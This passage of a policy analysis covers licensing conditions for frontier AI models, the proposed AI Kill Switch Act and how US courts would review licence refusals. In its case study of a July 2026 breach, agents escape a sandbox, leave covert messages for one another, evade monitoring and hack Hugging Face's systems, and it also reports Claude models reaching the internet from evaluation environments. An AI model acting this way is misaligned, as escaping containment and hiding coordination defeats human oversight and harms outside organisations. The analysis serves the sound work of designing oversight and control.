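Security is the most obvious condition to put in such a licence, because it reduces the risk that a criminal or a rival state steals a model. An inspector can count the people who can copy the weights, check that copying needs a second person's approval, and hire attackers to try to steal them. If the attackers fail, that doesn't prove the weights are safe from theft, just as a model's failure in a capability evaluation doesn't prove it lacks the capability. But company break-ins are common enough that engineers have a fair idea of which precautions help.

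A developer could meet the condition on paper by securing the finished model while neglecting copies saved during training or held by a partner. Security also does not prevent misuse by paying customers or stop a developer from publishing its weights.

Isolating the test environment matters because evaluators often remove a model's safeguards to test its capabilities thoroughly, which makes the model most dangerous during the test. An inspector can list every connection between the environment and the outside world, and have people and other models try to break out of it. Nobody has settled how secure such an environment must be. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) still lists secure evaluation infrastructure as an area for research.

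A company could easily evade a rule limited to the developer's own evaluations by calling a run "training" or handing the work to a contractor. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 of its own evaluation transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure in July. Anthropic found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had reached the internet from an outside evaluator's environment and got into real organisations' systems. The rule would have to cover every run in which a model can execute code, whoever hosts it.

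### The AI Kill Switch Act

An inspector can order a timed drill to check whether a company is able to shut down a model. Ted Lieu introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July with the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran. The bill would require companies to be able to stop a system from answering, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut it down.

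The bill covers a system only if developing it took more than $100 million of computing, measured at cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the revenue requirement could exclude a new model until the year after its release, though the Department of Homeland Security could change the definitions by rule.

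The bill does not require a drill. The department's rules would be due 90 days after enactment, but its standards for how to shut a system down would come up to 90 days later and would be voluntary. The department would not have to check whether a company could shut its system down until after it had ordered the company to act. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a power to stop is "a claim, not a fact" until someone has used or tested it. Lieu wrote that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure", which is a good argument for adding a drill to his bill.

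The power to give orders is narrower than its sponsors suggest. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes orders against a system that "can cause catastrophic harm", but under the text the Secretary must first determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. Such incidents include unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or costs $100 million, but also some that involve no injury, such as a system hiding a capability from a monitoring mechanism or interfering with a lawful instruction to shut down. A company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force, and the request would fail if the department did not answer it within five days. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day.

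A shutdown works only on models that the developer hosts. A company could rehearse a shutdown on a little-used product and later find that it could not switch off one that hospitals or banks depended on. The bill addresses part of this problem by having the department consider more gradual responses, such as limiting a system's speed or moving customers to an earlier version.

According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, wanted a vote before the Congress ended.

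### Monitoring, reporting and the people responsible

An authority could require developers to monitor every run in which a model uses tools, because nobody can stop a problem that nobody has noticed. It could check compliance by comparing the monitoring records with the list of runs. It could also plant a false warning and time the staff's response. A developer could satisfy a careless inspector by collecting alerts that nobody reads.

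Under Lieu's bill, companies would have to report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. A framework from Sen. Maria Cantwell, described by Crowell & Moring, calls for prompt reports when developers lose control of agents or critical safeguards fail. Reporting helps other companies fix the same weakness. But if the duty begins only when a company becomes aware of an incident, the company has a reason not to look for one, so the duty works properly only alongside compulsory monitoring.

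Even an honest report may cover too little. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate only the events of 7 to 13 July. The early warnings had come in May and June. An authority that made reports a licence condition would need the right to choose what outside investigators examine.

Governance is harder to check than monitoring, because a company can appoint people without giving them any real power. Rosenbacke and colleagues want each company to name the person who can stop a training run or a release, give the date that power took effect, report how many decisions changed after someone objected, and show that outsiders have watched it use or test a stop. The pay and promotion of whoever challenges a decision should not depend on the result. These details are easy to verify,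 but a company could easily inflate the count of changed decisions with trivial ones.

Good paperwork can hide bad judgement. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research that blames the Fukushima disaster partly on "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge beneath formally correct procedures. Organisational changes can also be hard to interpret. OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to a machine-written summary in the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). An inspector could quickly confirm the change and still not know whether the company had become less careful.

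### Insurance and staged release

A licence could require a developer to carry insurance, which an authority can check by reading the policy. Kierans and colleagues report that insurers, courts and credit-rating agencies increasingly judge nuclear operators by how well they manage risk, as well as by whether they meet the minimum rules. An insurer might judge AI developers the same way, at its own expense.

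Under compulsory insurance, an insurer would have little reason to worry about catastrophes that far exceed its cover. If the law required $10 billion of cover and a catastrophe cost $10 trillion, the insurer would pay a thousandth of the loss. With a 1% chance of catastrophe, a fair premium would be $100 million, against expected harm of $100 billion. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 leaves the same gap for American nuclear reactors by capping liability at what the industry can insure. Insurers also lack the loss records they would need to price AI risks, and a developer could buy a policy full of exclusions. Compulsory insurance makes more sense for break-ins, where losses are smaller and insurers already have experience.

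Staged release gives a model to a small group of users before everyone else. The capability thresholds in company frameworks and laws set duties for developers, but *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that they do little to determine who may obtain a capability. A licence could limit the number of users at each stage and require the company to know who they are, and an inspector could check both from account records. A company could still treat the early stages as a formality, or choose friendly users who report few problems.

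A small stage also reveals only frequent failures. If 1,000 people use a model every day for 30 days and nothing goes wrong, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about one in 10,000 per user per day. At that rate, 100 million daily users would experience 10,000 failures a day.

### The July 2026 breach

An incident involving OpenAI's agents tested most of these criteria. During training in May and June, agents bypassed the limits on their network access and began leaving messages for one another on a shared internal service. Staff rebuilt the service in early July and restarted a hacking evaluation. The agents regained internet access, and from 11 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for help with the evaluation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging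 Face breach* (2026) adds details from OpenAI's technical report.

| Criterion | What happened at OpenAI | Would enforcing it have mattered? |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold or company size | OpenAI spends far more than $1 billion a year on research | Only by bringing the company under the other conditions |
| Security of weights | The agents broke out, and the published accounts do not describe a theft of weights | Probably not |
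| Isolation | OpenAI had tested the environment | Only with repeated checks |
| Ability to shut down | Staff could have stopped the runs | No, since OpenAI already had it |
| Monitoring | The main monitoring system was not running on these evaluations | Probably |
| Incident reporting | Staff saw unauthorised internet access in late May | Possibly |
| A named person with a duty to stop | Staff let the evaluation continue after an alert on 27 June | Probably |
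| Insurance | The harm fell on other companies | Little |
| Staged release | The model mainly responsible was for internal use only | No |

The case for requiring monitoring is the strongest. OpenAI already used software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and it covered many large training runs and most internal use of coding agents. The company estimates that its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. That estimate is generous, because OpenAI improved the software using what it learned from the breach. But a rule requiring monitoring of every run with tools would only have extended what OpenAI was already doing, so an authority could have written it in April without foreseeing the breach.

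The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the breach. Staff traced it to agents using the improvised message board and let the evaluation continue. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This alarm was real, so the rule would have stopped the run if someone had classed it as most severe. A pause alone might not have been enough. After an outage in early July, the security team removed exposed credentials and closed a known weakness, but the agents had a new message board by 8 July. The managers responsible did not understand what colleagues had seen in May. A licence condition could have required a written explanation of the agents' behaviour before anyone approved a restart.

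OpenAI had tested and validated the environment, so an authority would probably have certified it as isolated in the spring. The agents escaped by combining previously unknown weaknesses. An authority that inspected again after the first escape in May would have had a better chance of preventing the breach than one that relied on a single approval.

Lieu's bill might not have covered the breach, although he introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its involvement. The bill excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast reads it as covering only systems that a company offers to others. The government could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents got out, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. OpenAI could answer that "other structured testing" has no such limit. Some exclusion is sensible, because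 companies might run fewer tests if they had to report every bad result, but Congress could limit it to behaviour that stays inside the test environment.

Without that exclusion, a report on the late-May escape would have been due around 10 June, a month before the breach. Officials would then have had to see a danger that OpenAI's own staff had missed.

Useful criteria are easy to pick after an incident. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board were among 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Requiring models to have a safe way to give up on impossible tasks might have helped more than insurance or staged release, but none of the criteria above includes that requirement. The UN's scientific panel on AI warned in September that stopping this incident offers no assurance that people can keep control of more capable systems.

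### Are these criteria arbitrary too?

Critics can object that nobody has validated these criteria. An authority cannot show that rehearsing a shutdown makes a company less likely to cause a catastrophe, so refusing a licence because a company has not rehearsed one may be as arbitrary as refusing it because of a bad test.

Supporters can reply that an inspector can at least establish whether a company met a condition, such as holding a rehearsal. Every company can know the conditions in advance, the authority can apply them equally, and a company that fails can fix the problem. Anthropic had none of these advantages in June, when nobody would tell it what would bring Fable 5 back. The reply is sound, but a condition can be easy to verify and still do nothing for safety. Supporters still need a reason to expect that a condition reduces risk, and some assurance that it will impose little burden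 if they are wrong.

These criteria differ most from a test of danger in their cost. A developer that fails a security inspection can fix its security, but one that fails a danger test may have no remedy, and the public then loses the model. On the earlier assumption that a year's delay costs $20 billion, a month spent meeting a condition costs about $1.7 billion. If the model has a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, the condition is worth having if it removes more than 1.7% of that risk. If it removes none, the loss is $1.7 billion, compared with $98 billion for refusing the model outright.

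At a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, a gate using the informative test would lose about $14 billion per model, but a condition that took a month to meet would be worth having if it removed more than 17% of the risk. It would be hard to argue that requiring a named decision-maker removes that much risk, and easier to argue that monitoring does. Twelve such conditions, met one after another, would delay a model for a year, so an authority that wanted a ban could achieve one by adding harmless-looking requirements.

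An authority can also test whether some of the conditions work. Suppose it staged 100 escapes a year at companies that monitor every run and 100 at companies that do not. If the first group caught 90 and the second 60, the difference would be far too large to be due to chance. This would show that monitoring every run helps catch escapes by the models and methods in the exercise, but not that catching escapes prevents a catastrophe. A much more capable model might also behave differently.

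None of these criteria deals with a well-run company whose new model may or may not help someone make a biological weapon. If the company's security, monitoring and shutdown drills are in order, an authority using only these criteria would license the model. Precautionary supporters of licensing would therefore have to add a rule for inconclusive tests, which brings back the original problem of making licensing decisions before that danger can be reliably tested.

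A legislature could also impose the same conditions without a licence, by fining companies that break them. Fines are probably enough for late reports and missed drills. But fining a developer doesn't recover stolen weights, so security is the condition that benefits most from inspection before training begins.

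## How courts would review a refusal made without validated tests

A developer that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model would almost certainly sue an authority that refused to license it. Critics of licensing predict that refusals made without a valid test would be arbitrary. American courts strike down arbitrary decisions, but they define "arbitrary" more narrowly than the critics do.

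Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a federal court must set aside an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful. The Supreme Court explained the standard in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). Car safety regulators had dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts because they expected drivers to detach the belts. The Court ruled against the regulators because they had never considered requiring airbags alone. An agency must examine the relevant evidence and explain how its decision follows from that evidence. It loses if it ignores an important part of the problem or if its explanation contradicts the evidence. An agency that cites "substantial uncertainty" must also explain why the uncertainty justifies its decision.

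These requirements concern the agency's reasoning, not how often it is right. Courts would overturn licensing decisions made by coin toss, but they might uphold an official's refusal of every model with inconclusive results if the statute put the burden of proof on developers, even though those results gave no clue to which models were dangerous. Courts would therefore accept something close to a ban more readily than a lottery. By the earlier arithmetic, a ban was also better than a lottery wherever refusing models was worthwhile at all.

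### The e-cigarette refusals

The best American precedent for refusing a product because evidence is missing concerns flavoured e-cigarettes. Since 2009, companies have needed the FDA's permission to sell a new tobacco product. The Fifth Circuit explained in *NicQuid v. Food & Drug Administration* (2026) that the FDA "shall deny" an application unless the applicant shows that the product would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The agency must weigh how likely smokers are to quit against how likely other people are to start. If the evidence is inconclusive, the product stays off the market.

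The FDA extended these rules to e-cigarettes in 2016 but never specified what form of evidence it wanted. It declined to publish a set of criteria for every product, and it suggested in guidance that applicants would probably not need new long-term studies. In 2021 it refused to let two companies, Triton and Vapetasia, sell liquids with names such as "Rainbow Road". It said that such flavours attract young people and that it had found no evidence of a benefit to adult smokers.

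The companies went to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. In January 2024 its full bench ruled for them 10 to 6, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *En Banc Fifth Circuit Rejects FDA's Vaping Regulation "Surprise Switcheroo"*. The majority thought the FDA had given instructions, watched the companies follow them, and then refused the applications for failing requirements it had not announced.

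The Supreme Court unanimously threw out that ruling on 2 April 2025, in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments*. *Court tosses out lower-court ruling against FDA in flavored vape dispute*, by the legal journalist Amy Howe, describes the reasoning. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that courts must not substitute their own judgment for the agency's. An agency may change its position if it shows that it knows it is doing so, explains the change and considers how far people had relied on the old position. Alito conceded that the FDA's documents suggested an agency "feeling its way toward a final stance". But he found its refusals consistent enough with its guidance on three disputed points: the kind of scientific evidence required, the comparison with tobacco-flavoured products, and the types of e-cigarette it would act against first.

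The Court sent one point back to the appeal court for reconsideration. The FDA had told companies that their plans for keeping e-cigarettes away from young people would be "critical", but then did not consider the plans. It argued that this made no difference, because it had later read and rejected similar plans from other companies. SCOTUSblog's *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* records that the appeal court had used the wrong standard in dismissing this argument.

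The FDA also won most of the other cases. Before the Supreme Court ruled, six federal appeals courts had upheld its refusals and two had found some of them arbitrary, according to Tobacco Reporter's *FDA Scores Win, but Industry Eyes PMTA Denial Challenge*. In June 2026 even the Fifth Circuit rejected a claim that the agency had relied on stale data. According to FDA Law Blog, the court concluded that the agency knew youth smoking had declined but had decided it was still a problem.

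These rulings would help an AI authority that refused a model before working out exactly what proof it wanted. But they would help less than they seem to, because the FDA had measured the harm. It could cite as many as 2.55 million young users in 2022 and studies linking flavours to regular use, and the applicants lacked evidence of a benefit. An authority worried about an engineered pandemic would have no such figures. The applicants could also have run a trial comparing smokers given flavoured products with smokers given tobacco-flavoured ones, but an AI developer can't run a trial that would show its model is unable to help start an epidemic.

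### A rule that nobody had published

The Supreme Court did not decide whether the FDA should have sought public comment before it began demanding comparative evidence. The Administrative Procedure Act generally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule and consider comments before the rule binds anyone. Agencies can instead develop standards case by case, as courts do, and the FDA said it had done so.

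The FDA refused e-liquids made by NicQuid because the company had no randomised trial, no study following users over time, and no other reliable evidence that its flavours helped smokers more than tobacco flavour did. On 19 August 2026 three Fifth Circuit judges held that the demand for such evidence was a binding rule that the agency had adopted without notice and comment. They cancelled the refusals and told the FDA to rethink the rule, adopt it properly or begin other suitable proceedings.

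The scale of the refusals was a large part of the judges' reasoning. According to the companies, the FDA had refused more than 1.2 million flavoured products and approved four, all menthol. It approved four more in May 2026, but the judges still saw a "de facto ban". They did not believe that a million applications could be so alike that each, judged on its own facts, deserved the same answer, and concluded that reviewers were treating the process as a formality.

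An AI authority might decide ten applications a year, so it could write a detailed decision on each, and a judge would more easily believe that it had considered them individually. But if its staff had instructions to refuse every model without a certain kind of evidence, the same objection would apply. The ruling is binding precedent in only three states, but companies based elsewhere can sometimes sue there, as NicQuid did by joining with a Texas retailer. Congress could stop AI developers from choosing a friendly court this way by sending all their cases to one court, as the FRONTIER Act would for challenges to final orders.

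### Acting before anyone has proved harm

The e-cigarette law put the burden on the applicant. Older cases show how courts treat uncertainty when the government has to justify a restriction.

In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), a federal appeals court in Washington upheld limits on lead in petrol by five votes to four. The law covered fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health, and the manufacturers argued that this required proof of actual harm. The majority held that a significant risk was enough, and that the agency could infer it from suggestive but inconclusive results. In what is probably the most useful sentence in American case law for supporters of licensing, they added that risk depends on the size of the harm as well as its likelihood, so a small chance of a great harm can qualify.

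The Supreme Court was stricter in the benzene case, *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980). Workplace safety officials had cut the permitted level of benzene, which causes leukaemia, from ten parts per million to one without showing that ten was dangerous. They had assumed that no level was safe. The lead opinion said that "safe" does not mean free of risk, and that the officials first had to find a significant risk at the existing level. They did not need scientific certainty and could make cautious assumptions. The opinion gave a one-in-a-billion chance of death as an example of a risk that is plainly not significant, and said a reasonable person might well consider one in a thousand significant.

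If the law required an authority to prove danger, one that could say only "we cannot rule it out" would fail this test. The illustrations do not directly set a limit for p, because they describe the risk to one person. By the reasoning in *Ethyl*, a much smaller chance would be significant if millions of people might die.

Courts defer most to agencies on predictions that nobody can yet check. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently buried nuclear waste would leak no radioactivity, although no permanent store existed. The Supreme Court upheld the assumption because a court should be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at "the frontiers of science", and because the commission had openly considered the uncertainty. The same deference would protect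 a decision to refuse or grant a licence, so a campaign group suing to stop the release of an approved model would face the same difficulty as a developer that had been turned down.

Until 2024, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges now decide for themselves what a law means, though Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion. An AI authority could expect courts to defer to its view of what a test result implies, but not to its reading of statutory words such as "significant" or "show".

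European judges have dealt with the precautionary principle more directly, because the EU treaties include it. In 1998 the EU banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed, out of concern that resistant bacteria would spread to people. Its maker, Pfizer, sued. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the EU's Court of First Instance held that a precautionary measure cannot rest on a "purely hypothetical" risk, meaning a conjecture with no scientific support, but that regulators also cannot aim for zero risk, because nobody can prove its complete absence. The court upheld the ban because there were enough data to make the danger credible, even though the EU's own scientific committee had advised that the evidence did not justify one. Under this reasoning, a regulator could probably refuse to license an AI model because of partial successes in a weapons evaluation,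 but not because of the elicitation gap alone, since every model has one.

### One refusal under two statutes

Suppose a developer reports that its model failed all 300 attempts at a proxy task for planning the production of a pathogen. The authority's testers, using better tools, get the model to succeed in 6 attempts out of 100. Nobody has established how success at the task relates to the chance of an epidemic. The authority refuses a licence, and the developer sues.

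Suppose first that the statute tells the authority to deny a licence unless the applicant shows that its model poses no significant risk of catastrophe. If the developer challenged a refusal, the authority would probably win. It would only have to explain that its own tests exposed weaknesses in the developer's tests, and that the developer offered no other evidence. The developer would have to persuade the court that the decision was invalid. Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan (2026), in *Texas Tobacco Barn v. United States Department of Health and Human Services*, states this as the ordinary rule for challenges to agency decisions.

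The developer would still have some good arguments. If the authority had licensed a rival model with similar results, it would have to explain the difference. If it had never considered a release limited to vetted users, the developer could cite *State Farm*, in which the agency had failed to consider requiring airbags. The developer's strongest argument would be that no evidence could have satisfied the authority. The FDA can at least describe a trial that a company might run. If the authority's lawyer could not describe a comparable test, a judge might conclude that the authority had turned a licensing law into a ban, and would decide without deference whether Congress had meant that.

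If the statute instead tells the authority to grant a licence unless it finds a significant risk of catastrophe, the 300 failures hardly matter, because the developer has nothing to prove. The authority has to show a significant risk, and it would struggle to do so with only the score of 6 successes in 100. Its case would be much stronger with testimony from biologists that people who have tried to make such a weapon usually failed at this step, and with evidence that users could get past the model's safeguards. A court that followed *Ethyl* and *Baltimore Gas* would then probably accept the authority's judgement even though nobody had validated the test.

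| What the authority can point to | Applicant must prove safety | Authority must prove danger |
|---|---|---|
| No existing test can rule the danger out | Uncertain, unless the statute says this is enough | Refusal falls |
| Its testers succeeded where the developer's failed | Refusal probably stands | Uncertain |
| The same, plus expert evidence of how the ability would help an attacker | Refusal stands | Refusal probably stands |
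| Results like those of a rival it licensed, with no explanation | Refusal falls | Refusal falls |

The burden of proof decides the outcome in the first two rows, which are also the most likely situations while tests remain poor. A developer that won in court might still not get a licence, because judges usually send a badly reasoned refusal back to the agency, which can refuse again for better reasons. The developer would be better placed under the second statute, because an agency that still could not find a significant risk would have to grant the licence.

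### Is a licence a prior restraint?

A developer might also argue that the Constitution forbids the licence requirement itself. A prior restraint is a government order that stops speech before it happens, and American courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. If publishing a model is a form of speech, a law that forbids publishing one without a licence looks like a prior restraint.

A dispute over encryption gives the argument some support. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government told him he needed an export licence. A federal district court held that the requirement was a prior restraint. In 1999 an appeals panel agreed, at least for source code, the form in which programmers read and write software. It objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline, and that no court could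 review a refusal. But the appeals court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, the government relaxed its rules, and the question never reached the Supreme Court.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, a study of the legal risks of restricting AI, conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to build a model but not its weights. They base this on the difference between code that people read and code that only instructs a machine. They think the First Amendment also protects text that people write with a model, but this is less certain, because in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a case about a teenager's death, to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

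Even if the First Amendment applies, Mark and Scher expect courts to allow licensing of releases as an "administrative prior restraint", a system of permits with procedures that protect the applicant. They contrast this with classifying AI research as secret, which the government could defend only by showing that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

The usual source for the procedures is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a state's system for approving films. The Court required that the censor decide within a short fixed period, that a court rule promptly, and that the censor go to court and prove the film was unprotected. An AI authority could accept the first two conditions, though its reviews would be somewhat less thorough. The third condition contradicts the precautionary case for licensing, which depends on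 making the developer prove safety. The authority might avoid that condition by relying on *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), a case about licences for sex shops. Three justices in that case thought the government need not bear the burden when a business needs the licence to operate and so has a strong reason to sue.

Free-speech law can also shift the burden of proof to the government. When California tried to restrict the sale of violent video games to children, the Supreme Court held in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) that the state bore the risk of uncertainty, so ambiguous evidence of harm was not enough. If judges saw a refusal as a response to the content of a model's output, that rule would defeat nearly every refusal based on inconclusive tests, whatever the statute said. If they saw it as a response to what the model does, they would apply a less demanding standard,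 but the government would still have to show that the harm was real and not conjectural.

How strictly courts apply the milder test depends on who made the judgement. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that could close TikTok, an app with about 170 million American users, to reduce the risk that China would collect their data. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied and accepted Congress's forecast as a reasonable inference, without requiring proof that China had already misused the data. The ruling is encouraging for a legislature that wants to license AI, but an official who refused to license a particular model could not count on as much deference.

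### Orders that escape review

All of this assumes that the developer can get a judge to examine the refusal. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the Commerce Department's export-control decisions from the parts of the Administrative Procedure Act that require public comment and provide for court review. A company therefore can't challenge an export order as arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act. It can still argue that the order violates the Constitution or that the department exceeded its powers. In 2022 Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company on the department's trade blacklist, made the second argument before the federal appeals court in Washington. The court set a very high standard for such claims, and the company failed to meet it.

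The order that took Claude Fable 5 off the market in June 2026 was probably of this type, since Just Security considers the 2018 law its most likely legal basis. Anthropic's best complaints are that similar models were treated unequally and that there was no stated way to end the suspension. These are strong points under *State Farm*, but if the order did rest on the 2018 law, they would have been no use in an ordinary lawsuit over it, because they are claims of arbitrariness.

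Anthropic would have had a harder case to make. According to Just Security, the department's power to require a licence by private letter covers activity that may involve weapons of mass destruction. If the department used that power, the company could have asked a court whether it covers finding flaws in software. The company could also have argued that letting a foreigner use a model over the internet is not an export. Its constitutional claims might have included free speech, the lack of any notice or hearing, and retaliation for its dispute with the Pentagon. The retaliation claim would have required evidence of officials' motives, which would have been hard to get from a secret process in a few days.

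No court had to decide any of this, because the department lifted the controls after 18 days. By December 2026 no American court appears to have ruled on a government order that kept a frontier model from the public. Anthropic's lawsuit over the Pentagon's supply-chain label concerns a different question, who may work with the armed forces. Predictions about how judges would review a refusal therefore rest on analogies with e-cigarettes, petrol and encryption, and a first case with unusual facts could prove them wrong.

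The drafts in Congress would open more of the process to judges. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would need a court order before it could stop a model. If Congress instead created a licensing authority and gave it the export-control exemption, refusals would almost always survive review. But the authority would then have little reason to avoid the main failures in June, which were unexplained decisions and unequal treatment of developers.

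### What the statute would have to say

Congress has to grant the licensing power explicitly. Courts are wary when an agency finds a major new power in an old, ambiguous law, so Mark and Scher conclude that licensing needs new legislation. An explicit grant also answers most of the objection that Congress has handed its lawmaking to officials. Judge Duncan rejected that objection to the e-cigarette rules because his court had already found that Congress had set a general policy and defined the products covered.

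Next comes the burden of proof. Smith, writing about licences in 2024, would make deployment depend on a demonstration that a model would behave "in a safe manner", although he describes the science of evaluation as "very much in its infancy". That wording puts the burden on the developer but invites the two arguments most likely to defeat a refusal. A developer could say, citing the benzene case, that "safe" cannot mean free of risk. It could then say that Congress would not have created a licence that nobody could obtain. Since *Loper Bright* the authority's own answer to either argument carries little weight, so the statute should answer them. A clause meant to survive might read:

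> The authority shall deny a licence unless the applicant shows, by the best available evidence, that release on the proposed terms would not pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm. If the authority has identified a credible way the model could cause such harm, it may deny a licence because the evidence is inconclusive.

The second sentence matters most because it shows judges that Congress foresaw that the tests might be inadequate and chose refusal anyway. The condition at the end keeps the authority within the limit set in *Pfizer*, because officials would have to describe a danger and support it with some evidence about the model. Congress has drafted a statute this way before. A year after the *Ethyl* decision, it replaced "will endanger" in the Clean Air Act with words covering pollution that officials could "reasonably" expect to endanger health, so that later courts would not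 have to infer permission to act early.

The clause needs to define catastrophic harm and "significant", or at least list what the authority must weigh. That list should either include benefits or expressly exclude them. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015) the Supreme Court faulted an agency for ignoring costs under a law that required it to regulate where "appropriate". A statute that didn't mention benefits would invite lawsuits over medical discoveries that a refused model might have led to.

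The authority would also have to publish the kinds of evidence it accepts. Mark and Scher expect slow rulemaking to be the biggest legal obstacle to licensing, because models change faster than agencies can consult. Congress could let the authority issue interim criteria at once and require public comment within, say, six months. The e-cigarette cases suggest that judges will accept criteria that change over time, provided the authority acknowledges each change and takes account of developers who ran the tests it previously requested.

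There should be some way to get a licence. It would be harder to call the scheme a ban in disguise if the authority could approve a monitored release to vetted users when the evidence for a full release was inconclusive. Judges applying free-speech law would also ask whether a smaller restriction would have been enough. If Congress wants no release of any kind until the science improves, it would do better to enact a prohibition openly than to leave an agency to defend one as a series of individual refusals.

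Deadlines matter for the same reason. *Freedman* suggests that if speech were involved, courts would not let an authority block a model by never deciding. If models were approved automatically at the deadline, the authority could still block a release, but developers would no longer need its approval. A statute could instead let the developer go to a judge once the deadline passed and keep the model unreleased until the judge ruled.

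A licensing law would need separate wording for penalties. In Judge Duncan's case, the government had fined a Texas shop $19,192 for selling an unapproved e-liquid. His court cancelled the fine because the Constitution entitled the shop to a jury, and the health department had decided the case itself. He distinguished the case from a Supreme Court ruling earlier in 2026, which allowed the communications regulator's fines because a company that refuses to pay can get a completely new trial. If an AI authority imposed fines of $1 million a day without offering a jury or a new trial, it would probably lose them on appeal. That would not affect its refusal of the licence.

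No statutory wording can keep the burden of proof on developers if the Supreme Court decides that releasing a model is speech and that a refusal targets its content. Congress could improve the law's chances by including findings about the danger and the evidence for them, which would give the Court a basis for deferring to Congress as it did in the TikTok case. The licensing authority could help by basing each refusal on what a model enables people to do, not on the opinions it expresses. Refusing permission to publish weights would then be easier to defend than restricting what a hosted model may tell its users.
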